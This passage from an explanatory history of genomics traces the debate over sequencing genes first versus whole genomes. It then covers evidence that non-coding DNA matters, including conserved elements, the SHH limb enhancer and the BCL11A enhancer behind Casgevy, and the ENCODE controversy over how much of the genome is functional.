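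Sulston thought the price of sequencing fell because people sequenced on a large scale, so somebody had to start, though advocates of genes first could argue that a falling price was a reason to wait. In a 1992 briefing paper for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, he argued against holding out for "still better instrumentation and ingenious genetic tricks". The chemist Aaron Klug, who directed Sulston's laboratory, gave the trust a medical reason. Citing the unfinished search for the Huntington's gene, he argued that once geneticists got within a few million letters of a gene like that, they should stop tracing markers through families and sequence the region.

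The trust also had an unusual amount of money because it had just sold shares in the Wellcome drug company. Its annual budget rose from £91 million to £200 million within a year. It agreed to fund a five-year plan costing £40 million to £50 million, which included sequencing the first 40 million letters of human DNA. The laboratory opened near Cambridge in 1993 as the Sanger Centre and went on to sequence a third of the human genome. Without the share sale, the British program might have stayed with cDNAs for much longer.

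Sulston saw cDNAs as "a means to an end", for much the same reasons as the National Research Council in 1988. By 1999 this view was close to official policy in the United States. The Department of Energy's Human Genome News concluded from the worm genome that biologists needed entire genomes to find all the genes and understand the non-coding DNA.

A genome sequence is also easier to check for missing parts. The worm consortium could list what it lacked: three gaps near the ends of chromosomes, two gaps elsewhere, four segments still in progress, 139 very small pieces and some long repeats. It also checked whether worm tags and random pieces of worm DNA appeared in the sequence, and concluded that the sequence covered more than 99 percent of the genome. Before 1998, nobody could have identified the worm genes that Kohara's tags had missed.

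### Venter changes strategy

By then Venter had also moved on to whole genomes. The method, called whole-genome shotgun sequencing, came from work on the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae*, which causes chest infections and meningitis in children. Venter's institute and Hamilton Smith of Johns Hopkins University broke its genome of 1.8 million letters into random pieces without mapping it first, read the pieces, and had a computer put them in order by their overlaps. According to Lewis, in *Sequencing Stakes*, the NIH refused to pay for the work in 1994, and refused again after Venter announced that 90 percent of the genome was assembled. The institute finished anyway in 1995, producing the first complete genome of a free-living organism.

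In May 1998 Venter announced a company, soon named Celera Genomics, that would do the same to the human genome. Perkin-Elmer, whose subsidiary made the leading sequencing machines, supplied the money and a faster new model. Russo recounts in *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* that the public project had so far produced only about 10 percent of the human sequence. A newcomer therefore had a chance of finishing first and selling subscriptions to the result.

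This was less of a reversal than it looks, because Venter had wanted to sequence part of a chromosome before he turned to tags. In 1991, chromosomal sequence had seemed too hard to interpret, but by 1998 researchers could use more than a million human tags to interpret it.

Many geneticists doubted that the method would work on human DNA, because it contains so many repeated sequences. Sulston compared assembling it to doing a jigsaw puzzle in which half the pieces show only grass or sky. Competition with Celera sped up the public project, which in 1999 moved the deadline for its draft from December 2001 to the spring of 2000. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Sulston, who was not a neutral judge, thought Celera's draft was no better than the public one and depended heavily on it, since the company had used the public data. Celera's scientists disputed this.

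### Using tags to find genes in the sequence

Biologists needed the tags even more once they had chromosome sequences. Human exons are short and far apart, and without tags, a program that looks for them has only faint statistical signals to use. A tag provides direct evidence because, when the program aligns it with the chromosome, it matches the exons and skips the introns. The breaks in the match show where each exon ends.

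The worm consortium called the tags "invaluable" for this work. Its prediction program was good at finding introns, and 92 percent of the introns it predicted exactly matched ones confirmed by tags and cDNAs. It was worse at finding where a gene began and ended, and it sometimes merged two neighboring genes or split one gene in two. Annotators used tags, among other evidence, to correct its predictions. *Using ESTs to improve the accuracy of de novo gene prediction* later measured the benefit of giving tags to a more advanced program. On the worm genome, the tags improved the program's sensitivity (the share of known genes whose whole structure it got right) by 14 percent and its specificity (the share of its predictions that were right) by 13 percent.

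Biologists therefore kept making tags long after the argument over sequencing only genes had ended. By March 2008, dbEST held more than 50 million tags from a wide range of organisms, according to *Meta Analysis of Gene Expression Data within and Across Species*.

### What "finished" meant

The draft announced at the White House in June 2000 covered 90 percent of the euchromatin, the more loosely packed DNA that contains most of the genes, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory explained at the time. The public project required the final version to have no more than one error in 10,000 letters and to be largely continuous along each chromosome. It declared the work complete in April 2003 and published the finished sequence, which had 2.85 billion letters and 341 gaps, in October 2004.

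The project could call this 99 percent complete because it counted only the euchromatin. It too had skipped part of the genome, leaving out most of the tightly packed DNA around the middle of each chromosome and some other long stretches of repeats. Few people expected to find many genes there, but the main obstacle was that software could not place a read of several hundred letters when it came from a repeat that continued for millions.

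Later machines could read tens of thousands of letters at a time, long enough to span many repeats and pick up small differences between the copies. In 2022, the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium used them to produce the first human sequence without gaps. The cells it came from had no Y chromosome, whose sequence followed in 2023. The Scientist's *The Long Road to Complete the Human Genome Project* describes the 2022 sequence as the real completion of the project. The consortium added or corrected nearly 200 million letters and predicted that they contained 99 protein-coding genes.

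## Evidence that DNA outside protein-coding genes matters, 2002 to 2024

Biologists could not tell from the human sequence alone which non-coding letters did anything. Computer programs could find many genes because coding DNA has a recognizable form, but *Unexpressed but Indispensable* (2004) explains that control sequences had no form that anyone knew how to search for. Biologists found that they could recognize important DNA by comparing species, even without knowing what the DNA did.

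### Comparing humans with mice

Useful DNA changes more slowly than useless DNA, because animals with harmful mutations leave fewer offspring. Biologists call a stretch of DNA "constrained" if it differs less between species than useless DNA does.

In 1988 the National Research Council recommended comparing the human and mouse genomes. An international consortium did so in December 2002, when it published a draft of the mouse genome. The two lineages separated about 75 million years ago, long enough for useless DNA to change a lot but not beyond recognition.

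The consortium first had to measure how much useless DNA had changed since humans and mice split from their common ancestor. It used old repeats, the remains of sequences that had copied themselves around the ancestor's genome and still sit in the same places in both species. Hardly any of them do anything now. The human and mouse copies match at about 67 percent of their letters, compared with 85 percent for coding DNA.

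A 50-letter window of useless DNA should therefore match at about 33 letters, give or take four. Some useless windows match better by luck, so a good match did not prove that a window was under selection. A window that matched at 40 letters had only about an even chance of being under selection, while one that matched at 47 had a better than 93 percent chance. To estimate the total, the consortium compared the distribution of scores for all the windows with the distribution for old repeats and counted the excess of good matches. The windows covered 25.2 percent of the human genome, and the excess made up at least 20.8 percent of them. Multiplying the two gives about 5 percent of the genome under selection.

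Coding DNA made up only about 1.5 percent. NHGRI's *The Mouse Genome And The Measure of Man* (2002), a statement from the National Human Genome Research Institute, which Watson had directed in its earlier form, noted that the constrained share was about three times what protein-coding genes could explain, and considerably more than scientists had expected. (Later estimates of how much of the genome has a function vary widely.)

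A complete collection of cDNAs would have contained less than half of this constrained DNA. It would have included the coding sequence and the untranslated ends of messenger RNAs, which make up about another 1 percent of the genome and are only partly under selection.

A catalog of tags would also have included some RNAs that work without coding for a protein. The best known is XIST. Female mammals have two X chromosomes in each cell, and XIST RNA spreads over one of them and shuts down most of its genes. The RNA ends in a run of A's like most messenger RNAs, so cDNA libraries include it, and biologists discovered the human gene that way in 1991. But its tag would have looked like any other tag without a match, and biologists couldn't have told from the tag alone that the RNA never became a protein.

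Constraint is a much better guide to important DNA than whether a cell copies it into messenger RNA, but biologists could not have used it to save money on sequencing, because they had to sequence the useless DNA too. The method also misses DNA that gained a function in only one of the two lineages, and spacer DNA, where the length matters but not the exact sequence.

### Brenner's pufferfish

Sydney Brenner had meanwhile found another way to avoid the cost of sequencing junk DNA. In the early 1990s he, Greg Elgar and other colleagues began studying the genome of the pufferfish *Fugu rubripes*. Because this genome is compact, sequencing all of it would cost only an eighth as much as sequencing the human genome. Biologists could then use the fish genes to find the human ones. An international group published a draft of the fish's genome in 2002.

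The pufferfish was just as useful for finding non-coding DNA that matters. Humans and pufferfish last had a common ancestor about 450 million years ago. Since then, useless DNA has changed so much that computers can no longer align the two species' versions, and chance matches are rare. If a long stretch of non-coding DNA still matches, natural selection has almost certainly preserved it.

Elgar's group searched both genomes for such stretches in *Highly Conserved Non-Coding Sequences Are Associated with Vertebrate Development* (Woolfe, Goodson and colleagues, 2004). They masked most of the fish's coding DNA and compared the rest with the human genome, which gave 19,744 matches. Of these, 4,400 were at least 100 letters long. After the group removed repeats, leftover coding sequence and known RNA genes, 1,373 elements remained. The average element had 199 letters and was 84 percent identical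 in the two species, a higher percentage than for their coding DNA. The group found none of the elements in sea squirts, flies or worms.

Most of the elements sit in clusters, and 93 percent of the clusters lie within 500,000 letters of a gene that helps control development or switch other genes on and off. On average, an element is 182,000 letters from the start of the nearest gene, and 12 elements are more than a million letters from any known gene. A genes-first program that read only a few thousand letters on either side of each gene would have missed most of the elements.

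To test whether the elements had a function, Woolfe and colleagues injected them into zebrafish embryos with a gene for a green fluorescent protein. The gene's own switch was too weak to turn it on, so cells would glow only if the injected element acted as an enhancer. They tested 25 elements near four developmental genes, in an average of 188 embryos each. Twenty-three elements produced a glow, in 4 to 44 percent of embryos depending on the element, while control DNA produced essentially none. Elements from around *PAX6*, a gene required for eye formation, produced a glow mostly in the eye.

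These results are good evidence that the method finds enhancers, but they do not show that 92 percent of the 1,373 elements are enhancers, because only ten of the tested elements came from that list. The other 15 came from a more sensitive search around the chosen genes, all of which were already known to direct development. Some elements were also active in tissues where the neighboring gene is normally off. Elements near *SHH*, for example, were active in muscle. The group suggested that other sequences may normally suppress an enhancer in those tissues, or that it had matched some elements with the wrong gene.

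The same paper contains a direct test of what cDNA collections had missed. About 80 of the 1,373 elements lay in the untranslated ends of known messenger RNAs. A similar number matched expressed sequence tags, but mostly because chromosomal DNA or unfinished RNA had contaminated the libraries. The remaining 1,200 or so, nearly nine in ten, matched no expressed sequence in any database, although laboratories had collected millions of tags over more than a decade.

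But comparison with the pufferfish is a very strict test. The 1,373 elements add up to 273,000 letters. The mouse comparison implied about 100 million letters of constrained non-coding DNA, so the pufferfish comparison found less than 0.3 percent of it. Most of the rest evolved too recently, or has changed too much, to be recognizable in a fish.

### Ultraconserved elements

In 2004, a group led by Gill Bejerano and David Haussler found a more extreme kind of conservation when they searched the human, mouse and rat genomes for stretches of at least 200 letters that were identical in all three. UC Santa Cruz's *Surprising ‘ultra-conserved’ regions discovered in human genome* reports that they found 481, which they called ultraconserved elements, and that fewer than a quarter overlapped coding DNA.

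Chance cannot explain a run of 200 identical letters in human and mouse DNA. If the two genomes agree at two-thirds of their letters, the probability that 200 letters in a row all match is (2/3)^200, or about 6 in 10^36. Even with three billion possible starting positions, we would not expect to find one such run.

An unusually low mutation rate could also explain why the elements are so well conserved, even if they do nothing. Biologists tested this by comparing the DNA of living people. If mutations seldom occurred in the elements, both rare and common variants should be scarce there. *Ultraconserved enhancer function does not require perfect sequence conservation* (Snetkova, Ypsilanti and colleagues, 2021) summarizes evidence that common variants are scarce in the elements but rare ones are about as frequent as in the rest of the genome. Mutations must therefore arise at a normal rate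 and disappear before they can spread, as they would if they were harmful.

Many biologists concluded that an animal could hardly live without these elements. Ahituv, Zhu and colleagues (2007), in *Deletion of Ultraconserved Elements Yields Viable Mice*, tested this by deleting four of them, each in a separate line of mice. They chose elements whose loss should have been noticeable, since all four acted as enhancers in mouse embryos and lay near genes that cause obvious defects when broken. One, 731 letters long, lay next to *Arx*, a gene without which male mice die soon after birth.

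All four lines of mice lived, grew and bred normally. Their litters were the usual size, and none of the 16 animals the group followed from each line died in the first 25 weeks. The group examined the organs that the neighboring genes affect and found nothing clearly wrong. Of 102 mice missing one of the elements, two had only a single kidney, compared with none of 30 normal littermates. That difference could be due to chance, because if 2 percent of normal mice had a single kidney, more than half of all samples of 30 would still contain none.

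Mice that lost some of the best-preserved DNA in their genome seemed healthy. "That was shocking—those mice should have been dead," the Berkeley geneticist Diane Dickel later said in Scientific American's *“Dark Matter” DNA Influences Brain Development*. The result is a serious objection to treating constraint as a measure of importance, and it suggests that a biologist who wanted to skip that DNA might have had good reason.

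Ahituv and colleagues suggested that the damage might show only outside the laboratory or over many generations, or that other enhancers might be doing the same job. A laboratory could also miss a small effect. If losing an element reduced the number of surviving offspring by one in 10,000, a laboratory would need, very roughly, a hundred million mice to detect the loss by counting pups. By Orgel and Crick's reasoning, natural selection would take several times 10,000 generations to remove the defect, which for mice is a few tens of thousands of years.

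For *Ultraconserved Enhancers Are Required for Normal Development* (2018), Dickel and her colleagues deleted four ultraconserved enhancers near *Arx* in mice, singly and in pairs, and examined the animals more closely. The mice again lived and bred, but nearly all the lines had abnormal brains or grew poorly. Elnitski and Ovcharenko report in *The hypothesis of ultraconserved enhancer dispensability overturned* (2018) that some mice weighed up to 15 percent less than normal during development and some had lost 62 percent of one type of nerve cell. Others had a misshapen hippocampus. Dickel suspected that such animals would do badly in the wild, but nobody had tested this by releasing any.

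Related experiments by the same laboratory, on enhancers of two genes that shape the limbs, supported the idea that enhancers back each other up. Deleting one enhancer had no visible effect, but deleting a pair altered the skeleton, in some cases adding toes. Elnitski and Ovcharenko report that more than 1,000 mouse genes have at least five enhancers with overlapping activity. Biologists who delete enhancers one at a time and look for sick mice will therefore underestimate how many enhancers matter.

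These experiments explain why selection would preserve the elements, but not why it would preserve every letter. Snetkova and colleagues changed 2, 5 or 20 percent of the letters in 23 ultraconserved enhancers. In mouse embryos, 19 of the 23 still worked normally in at least one altered version. When the group put two altered versions of one enhancer back into its natural place near *Arx*, the version that had worked in the embryo test left the brain normal, and the version that had failed changed the number of certain nerve cells. In another comparison, ultraconserved sequences were no more likely to be enhancers than slightly less conserved ones. Perfect conservation may reflect another function that nobody has found.

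### What association studies found

Mouse experiments are a slow way to learn which human DNA affects health. From about 2005, geneticists could also look for it directly by comparing large numbers of people in genome-wide association studies. In each person, they read perhaps half a million or a million positions in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. At each position, they check whether people with a disease carry one of the letters more often than people without it or, for a trait such as height, whether people with one letter tend to be taller.

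With a million tests, 50,000 positions would pass the usual one-in-20 standard by chance. Geneticists therefore usually accept an association only if chance would produce one that strong less than once in 20 million tests. They do not need to guess beforehand which genes are involved, so they can find DNA that nobody had thought to study.

Most of the variants found by genome-wide association studies lie outside protein-coding DNA. The best-known count, by Matthew Maurano and colleagues in 2012, and the review *Approaches for establishing the function of regulatory genetic variants involved in disease* both put the non-coding share at more than 90 percent.

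This figure is weaker evidence that non-coding DNA matters than people often take it to be, because about 98.5 percent of the genome is non-coding. If associations fell at random, 98.5 percent of them would land there, so 90 percent is fewer than chance predicts. Coding DNA makes up 1.5 percent of the genome but could have as much as 10 percent of the associations, nearly seven times its share, so genes were still the best place to start per letter of DNA.

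An associated variant also may not be the one that causes the disease. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so nearby variants are usually inherited together. If a harmful letter sits in an exon, harmless letters in the introns on either side will show nearly the same association, and the study may have tested only the harmless ones. *Fetal Hemoglobin Modulation in Sickle Cell Disease*, a 2026 review, gives the same warning about the variants discussed below. An association marks a region that may be tens of thousands of letters long and contain dozens of candidate variants. It also does not identify the affected gene, since an enhancer may act on a gene that is far away.

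The stronger evidence comes from where the associations fall within non-coding DNA. When a cell uses a control sequence, the DNA there is usually open, so the enzyme DNase I can cut it easily. Biologists can map these open sites in different cell types. The review of regulatory variants reports that associated variants fall in them significantly more often than chance predicts. Associated variants also overlap more than expected with variants that change how much messenger RNA a gene produces. If most of the associations were due to undiscovered coding mutations, their concentration in control sequences would be hard to explain.

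Researchers have worked out what a few non-coding variants do. One variant associated with kidney cancer lies in an enhancer of *CCND1*, a gene that helps cells to divide, and weakens the binding of a protein that responds to low oxygen. In *The Genetic and Mechanistic Basis for Variation in Gene Regulation*, Pai, Pritchard and Gilad (2015) treated the central role of non-coding variants in common disease as well established, but added that until recently little had been known about how most of them worked.

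### The limb enhancer

The clearest proof that non-coding DNA matters comes from families in which one changed letter has a visible effect. Some people are born with extra fingers on the thumb side of the hand, or with thumbs with three bones instead of two. Geneticists traced the condition to a stretch of about 500,000 letters on chromosome 7 by following DNA markers through several large families. According to *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome*, later studies narrowed the location to the fifth intron of the gene *LMBR1*.

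A laboratory accident helped to explain why. Researchers had inserted foreign DNA into mice for another purpose, and in one line, which they named Sasquatch, the DNA landed in the same intron and the mice grew extra toes. Cells on the little-finger side of the growing limb normally make a protein called Sonic hedgehog, whose concentration affects how many digits form and which kind each becomes. In Sasquatch mice, cells on the thumb side made it too, according to *Sonic Hedgehog Signaling in Limb Development*.

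The gene for Sonic hedgehog, *SHH*, is almost a million letters from the intron, with other genes in between. Biologists confirmed the connection by deleting the enhancer in mice. The limb buds then made no Sonic hedgehog, and the limbs were stunted as they are in mice without the gene. The rest of the body developed normally, whereas mice without the gene have defects in many organs. So the enhancer controls *SHH* in the limbs and apparently nowhere else.

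The core of the enhancer is about 780 letters long. Lettice, Williamson and colleagues (2014), in *Development of five digits is controlled by a bipartite long-range cis-regulator*, found that it has two sections. One determines where and when *SHH* turns on, but works mainly at short range. The other lets the enhancer act over a long distance and helps cause the change in chromosome folding that accompanies the gene's activity.

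Well over 20 single-letter changes in this enhancer are associated with limb defects, according to *Fibroblast growth factors (FGFs) prime the limb specific Shh enhancer*. *Functional categorization of gene regulatory variants that cause Mendelian conditions*, a 2024 catalog of regulatory mutations that cause inherited disorders, also lists duplications of the whole enhancer and a patient with extra digits whose chromosomes 5 and 7 had exchanged pieces, with one break at the enhancer. Mutations that disable the *SHH* gene itself cause a different condition, holoprosencephaly, in which the front of the brain fails to divide properly into two halves, so no one would have expected the extra digits from the coding sequence alone.

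A cDNA catalog would not have included this enhancer, and it would probably have led researchers to the wrong gene. Cells throughout the body express *LMBR1*, so its cDNA would have been easy to find. A geneticist who had traced the condition to chromosome 7 would have found *LMBR1* in the right place and sequenced its exons in patients without finding the mutation. A test that sequences only a patient's coding DNA also misses the mutation, because the enhancer is in an intron.

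Researchers did not need the whole genome to find the enhancer. Once they had traced the condition to a stretch of 500,000 letters, they could have sequenced only that stretch, as Aaron Klug had recommended for the Huntington's gene. But they would have had to read all of it and compare it with other species or with many healthy people to tell which differences mattered. The enhancer is among the 1,373 elements in the comparison with the pufferfish.

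### BCL11A and sickle cell disease

In the other well-studied case, an association study led to a treatment. People with sickle cell disease have a mutation in the gene for beta-globin that distorts their red blood cells. Before birth, red cells use a different protein, gamma-globin, to make fetal hemoglobin. The body switches to beta-globin around birth, but some people keep making a little fetal hemoglobin all their lives. Doctors had noticed that sickle cell patients who make more of it tend to be less ill, so they wanted to know what controls the switch.

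*Genomic approaches to identifying targets for treating β hemoglobinopathies* describes a 2007 study in which researchers in Britain compared 179 healthy, unrelated people from a register of twins, all in the top or bottom 5 percent for the number of red cells containing fetal hemoglobin. The study worked with a tiny sample for an association study, partly because people at the extremes are more likely to differ in the relevant DNA, and partly because the effects were unusually large. A few regions of the genome explain between 10 and 50 percent of the variation in fetal hemoglobin within a population.

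One of the regions, on chromosome 2, contained *BCL11A*, a gene that biologists had studied for its role in the brain and in B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies. Nobody had recognized its connection to hemoglobin, according to *The genetics of human hematopoiesis and its disruption in disease*. Larger studies soon found the same association in Sardinians, African Americans and several Asian groups. Laboratory work then showed that the BCL11A protein shuts off the gamma-globin genes. *Curing Sickle Cell Disease by Allogeneic Hematopoietic Stem Cell (HSC) Transplantation* reports that when researchers inactivated *BCL11A* in mice with sickle cell disease, the symptoms went away.

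That made *BCL11A* an attractive but risky target. People born with a broken copy have disorders of brain development. Altering only blood-forming stem cells would spare the brain, but those cells also produce B cells, which need the gene. As *The Journey of Gene Therapy in Sickle Cell Disease* explains, researchers had to learn how the gene worked and find a specific place to target it.

The variants linked to fetal hemoglobin were in an intron of *BCL11A*, and in 2013 researchers showed that they lay in an enhancer that is active in the cells that become red blood cells. B cells don't need this enhancer to use the gene. Disabling it would therefore lower BCL11A in red cells without lowering it elsewhere.

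This research led to Casgevy, a treatment that uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Doctors collect a patient's blood-forming stem cells, and technicians use CRISPR to cut the DNA inside the enhancer. When the cells repair the cut, they usually lose or gain a few DNA letters, which destroys a site where an activating protein binds. The patient has chemotherapy to clear out the old stem cells and then gets the edited ones back. The edited cells still have the beta-globin mutation, but the red cells they produce make less BCL11A and much more fetal hemoglobin. British regulators approved Casgevy in November 2023, and American regulators approved it in December.

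The natural variants in this enhancer change fetal hemoglobin much less than the edit does. A weak association can therefore lead to a strong treatment, because researchers can disrupt a sequence far more than common variants do.

A cDNA catalog would have contained *BCL11A*, probably from a brain library, and the gamma-globin genes, from fetal blood. It would not have linked *BCL11A* to those genes or contained the enhancer. Researchers might still have discovered by other means that BCL11A controls fetal hemoglobin, but they would have known only how to disable the gene in every blood cell.

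On the same day in December 2023, American regulators also approved Lyfgenia, which takes a different approach. It gives the patient's stem cells an extra gene for a modified beta-globin that resists sickling. Its designers had to add noncoding control sequences from the globin region of chromosome 11, because without them red cells would have made too little of the protein.

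## The dispute over how much of the genome has a function, 2007 to 2026

The enhancers of *SHH* and *BCL11A* prove that some non-coding DNA matters, but a few cases can't show how much of it does. In 2003 a consortium of laboratories began the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), a project to catalog the working parts of human DNA, mostly by recording what cells do to it. The pilot phase covered a chosen 1 percent of the genome. From the results, published in 2007, the consortium estimated that cells copy as much as 93 percent of the genome into RNA in at least one cell type, according to the review *The Human Transcriptome*. In the review's own analysis of individual tissues, the assembled RNA sequences rarely covered more than 5 percent of the genome.

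Both figures can be right. DNA counts toward the first if a single cell type makes a detectable trace of RNA from it, but counts toward the second only if one tissue contains enough of that RNA to reconstruct the transcript.

### How ENCODE reached 80 percent

The consortium then extended the work to the whole genome. It published 30 papers together on September 5, 2012, after five years of work by more than 400 scientists, according to Birney (2012), in *encode my own thoughts*, the blog of the project's lead analyst. The main paper, *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2012), assigned "biochemical functions" to 80 percent of the genome. It defined a functional element as a stretch of DNA that encodes a product, such as a protein or an RNA, or that "displays a reproducible biochemical signature". Four kinds of evidence supplied most of the total:

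| What the consortium looked for | How it looked | Share of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| RNA copies of the DNA | Sequencing long RNAs and matching them to the genome | 62% |
| Chemical tags on histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around | Pulling out tagged histones with antibodies and sequencing the attached DNA | 56.1% |
| Open DNA | Cutting it with the enzyme DNase I | 15.2% |
| DNA with one of 119 proteins bound to it | Pulling out the protein with antibodies and sequencing the attached DNA | 8.1% |
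| At least one ENCODE element | | 80.4% |

The first four shares add up to more than 80.4 percent because they overlap. A stretch of DNA counted if it had one event in any of the 147 cell types, so the total could only rise as the project studied more cells. In the cell types it studied most closely, an average of 1 percent of the genome was open in each type, but 3.9 percent was open in at least one.

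Introns account for much of the RNA. A cell transcribes a whole gene before it cuts the introns out, and protein-coding genes span almost 40 percent of the genome, although their coding sequence makes up only 1.22 percent. Counting all transcribed DNA as functional would therefore assign a function to nearly 40 percent of the genome even if every intron were useless.

The paper also gave narrower counts. Open DNA and protein-binding regions together covered 19.4 percent of the genome. The strictest count, 8.5 percent, included only recognizable binding sequences and "footprints", the short stretches that a bound protein shields from DNase I. But the paper's summary gave 80 percent, and Palazzo and Gregory recall that the media paid a lot of attention to reports that ENCODE had refuted the idea of junk DNA.

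### Two meanings of function

Hemoglobin carries oxygen and makes blood red, but natural selection has kept its genes working because it carries oxygen. Doolittle and Brunet call this kind of function a selected effect, meaning what a part does that explains why selection has kept it. A causal role is whatever a part contributes to a larger system, regardless of why it is there. ENCODE's definition of function was looser than either because it included protein binding, and a protein can bind to a stretch of DNA without causing anything else to happen.

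By that definition, 80 percent of the genome could have a function even if 90 percent of it were junk. ENCODE's result contradicts the junk hypothesis only if the events it recorded help the organism.

There is a specific reason to doubt this for much of human DNA. About half of the genome consists of sequences that once copied themselves from place to place, or the remains of such sequences. Some carry their own genes and switches, and a cell's proteins bind and transcribe these like any others. Doolittle and Brunet agree that these switches have a function, but say that function is to spread the sequence itself. Evolution has turned a few of them into switches for human genes, but that doesn't explain why the rest are there.

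Dan Graur, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Houston, and several colleagues objected in 2013 that ENCODE had ignored evolution. If 80 percent of the genome had a function but selection preserved only about 10 percent, the other 70 percent would have to keep working indefinitely as it accumulated mutations. They thought this was absurd. But their argument depends on the 10 percent figure, and ENCODE's defenders thought the true share could be higher.

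The exchange was bad-tempered. In *The ENCODE project*, Eddy (2013) blamed ENCODE's publicity for a misleading story that "all the textbooks are wrong". He also complained that one especially vitriolic critique had then led journalists to write about the tone of the dispute rather than its substance.

### Genome size and mutations

In a 2013 paper, Doolittle turned the old puzzle about genome size into a thought experiment. Suppose biologists ran ENCODE's tests on a lungfish, whose genome is far larger than ours. If they found about as many elements as in humans, most of the lungfish's DNA would have no function even by ENCODE's standard. If they found many times more, then lungfish are much more complex than people, lungfish need many more elements to do the same jobs, or the tests pick up events that do nothing for the animal. Freethought Blogs' *We need a sociologist of science…or a philosopher*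 (2013) welcomed the paper.

Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, replied that some species have large genomes because an ancestor duplicated its entire set of chromosomes. This explains some large genomes, but not how a pufferfish can live with so little DNA.

Ohno's argument from mutations also had a modern version. Each child is born with roughly 70 new mutations. Suppose one in ten of those in functional DNA is harmful. If 80 percent of the genome is functional, 56 of the 70 fall in functional DNA, and the number of harmful mutations, *U*, is 5.6. If each harmful mutation lowers the chance of surviving and reproducing independently of the others, the population's average fitness settles at e^(−*U*) times the fitness of someone with no harmful mutations. To keep the population the same size, two children per couple have to survive and reproduce,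 so each couple needs about 2e^*U* children, which is about 540. If only 10 percent of the genome is functional, *U* is 0.7 and each couple needs about four.

The result depends heavily on the guess that one in ten changes to functional DNA is harmful. At one in 50, couples would need only about six children even if 80 percent of the genome were functional. But then 49 in 50 changes to that DNA would be harmless, which is close to what biologists mean by junk. The calculation also overstates the burden if selection mostly removes people who carry unusually many harmful mutations. According to Scientific American's *Friction over Function*, mathematical models of evolution suggest that at least 85 to 90 percent of the genome is not critical to health. Sean Eddy, a genomics researcher who had helped to plan ENCODE, told the magazine that the genome looked more like "a glorious mess" than a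 perfect machine.

### Eddy's control and ENCODE's reply

Eddy also pointed out that ENCODE lacked a control. Proteins that bind DNA recognize short sequences, which also occur by chance. A particular run of six letters should occur about once in every 4^6, or 4,096, letters of random DNA, which works out to more than 700,000 times on one strand of the human genome. Some binding and transcription would therefore happen even in DNA with no function. Eddy proposed measuring this background activity by putting millions of letters of random DNA into human cells and running ENCODE's tests on it, because only activity above that level would need an explanation.

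The consortium gave its considered reply in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (Kellis, Wold and colleagues, 2014), which conceded that biochemical signatures "cannot be interpreted as definitive proof of function on their own". The protein GATA1, for instance, is essential at some enhancers in developing red blood cells, but it also binds many other sites that show no sign of function. Cells made RNA from about 75 percent of the genome, but 70 percent of the DNA covered by RNAs ending in a run of A's produced less than about one copy per cell. Kellis and colleagues didn't expect all of this RNA to be useful, because a cell would have to devote a great deal of its resources to proofreading to prevent every stray transcript.

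They also acknowledged that the tests for bound proteins mark several hundred letters at a time, though the binding site is usually 6 to 15 letters long. In the 2012 data, the bound regions average about 363 letters.

They didn't concede that the rest was junk. Stronger signals tended to fall in better-conserved DNA, so DNA with both was very likely functional, but nobody could yet tell which weak signals reflected function and which were noise. They called the maps themselves "far more important than any interim estimate" of the functional share. That is a fair defense of the project, since a biologist studying a disease can use a map of open DNA without believing that all of it matters, but it does little to defend the 80 percent figure. By 2020 the consortium had narrowed its definition of function, and *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* required a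 biochemical activity to have a "mechanistic" role in regulating genes or the genome.

### Tests with random DNA

Gvozdenov, Barcutean and Struhl (2023) tried Eddy's control in yeast, where it was easiest to do. They put a randomly generated sequence into yeast cells, and the cells transcribed it about as much as they do a typical yeast gene. Transcription alone is therefore hardly evidence of function in yeast.

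Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, took about 100,000 letters of human DNA around the gene *HPRT1* and built a copy with the letters in reverse order. Reversing the sequence keeps its overall composition and the positions of repeats but scrambles any gene or switch. They put the natural and reversed versions into yeast and mouse embryonic stem cells.

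Yeast transcribed both versions along their whole length, from about three times as many starting points per 100,000 letters as in its own genome. To check that these starting points worked, the group chose eight and put each in front of a gene that the yeast needed to grow without the nutrient histidine, and all eight strains grew.

In the mouse cells, the natural human gene worked normally. The reversed version was silent, and the group detected between zero and four pieces of RNA from it, compared with a median of 10 to 30 from equally long stretches of mouse DNA without genes. The reversed DNA also attracted a histone tag associated with silenced DNA. One possible reason was that reversal turns every G followed by C into a C followed by G, a pair that is rare in mammals and attracts this tag. When the group built another version without these pairs, most of the tag disappeared, but the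 DNA stayed silent.

This result counts against the view that mammalian cells transcribe almost anything. But it comes from one sequence in one type of cell, and a sequence of 100,000 letters could lack a cluster of transcription starting points by chance. In *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise*, Adey, Maddock and colleagues (2026) estimated that these clusters would lie about 66,000 letters apart on average in a reversed human genome. If the clusters were scattered at random, about one stretch in five as long as Camellato's would contain none.

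Adey and colleagues got that estimate from Puffin-D, a deep-learning model that uses only the DNA sequence to predict where transcription starts. They first checked that it predicted no transcription in Camellato's reversed sequences. Then they ran it on a computer-reversed copy of the entire human genome. The model predicted about 523,000 starting points, compared with 2.26 million in the real genome, so background noise would explain less than a quarter of the real genome's starting points.

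But the result depended on how they randomized the DNA. They got about 445,000 starting points when they shuffled nearby letters while keeping the local frequencies of letter pairs, but 101 when they shuffled single letters across the whole genome. A model trained on real human DNA may also be unreliable on sequences that look nothing like it.

The same laboratory has also been testing real cells, from a human cell line that a Japanese group had made with a large part of the genome of the plant *Arabidopsis* in one chromosome. The plant's ancestors parted from ours so long ago that its DNA should contain few signals that evolved for human cells. Larry Moran, a biochemist who has long defended the junk hypothesis, relayed an early result from *New Scientist* in *The activity of "random" DNA supports the junk DNA model* (2025), a post on the blog Sandwalk. The plant's non-coding DNA had about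 80 percent as many starting points per thousand letters as human non-coding DNA. Moran concluded that almost all of the activity ENCODE had recorded was noise.

The researchers themselves were more cautious. Two months later, in the conference abstract *The levels of background transcription and splicing in the human genome*, Ganley, Adey and colleagues (2026) reported that human cells transcribed the plant DNA at mostly random places, but more sparsely than their own DNA. The difference was largest for RNAs ending in a run of A's. The researchers described human transcription as "a mix of background noise and function".

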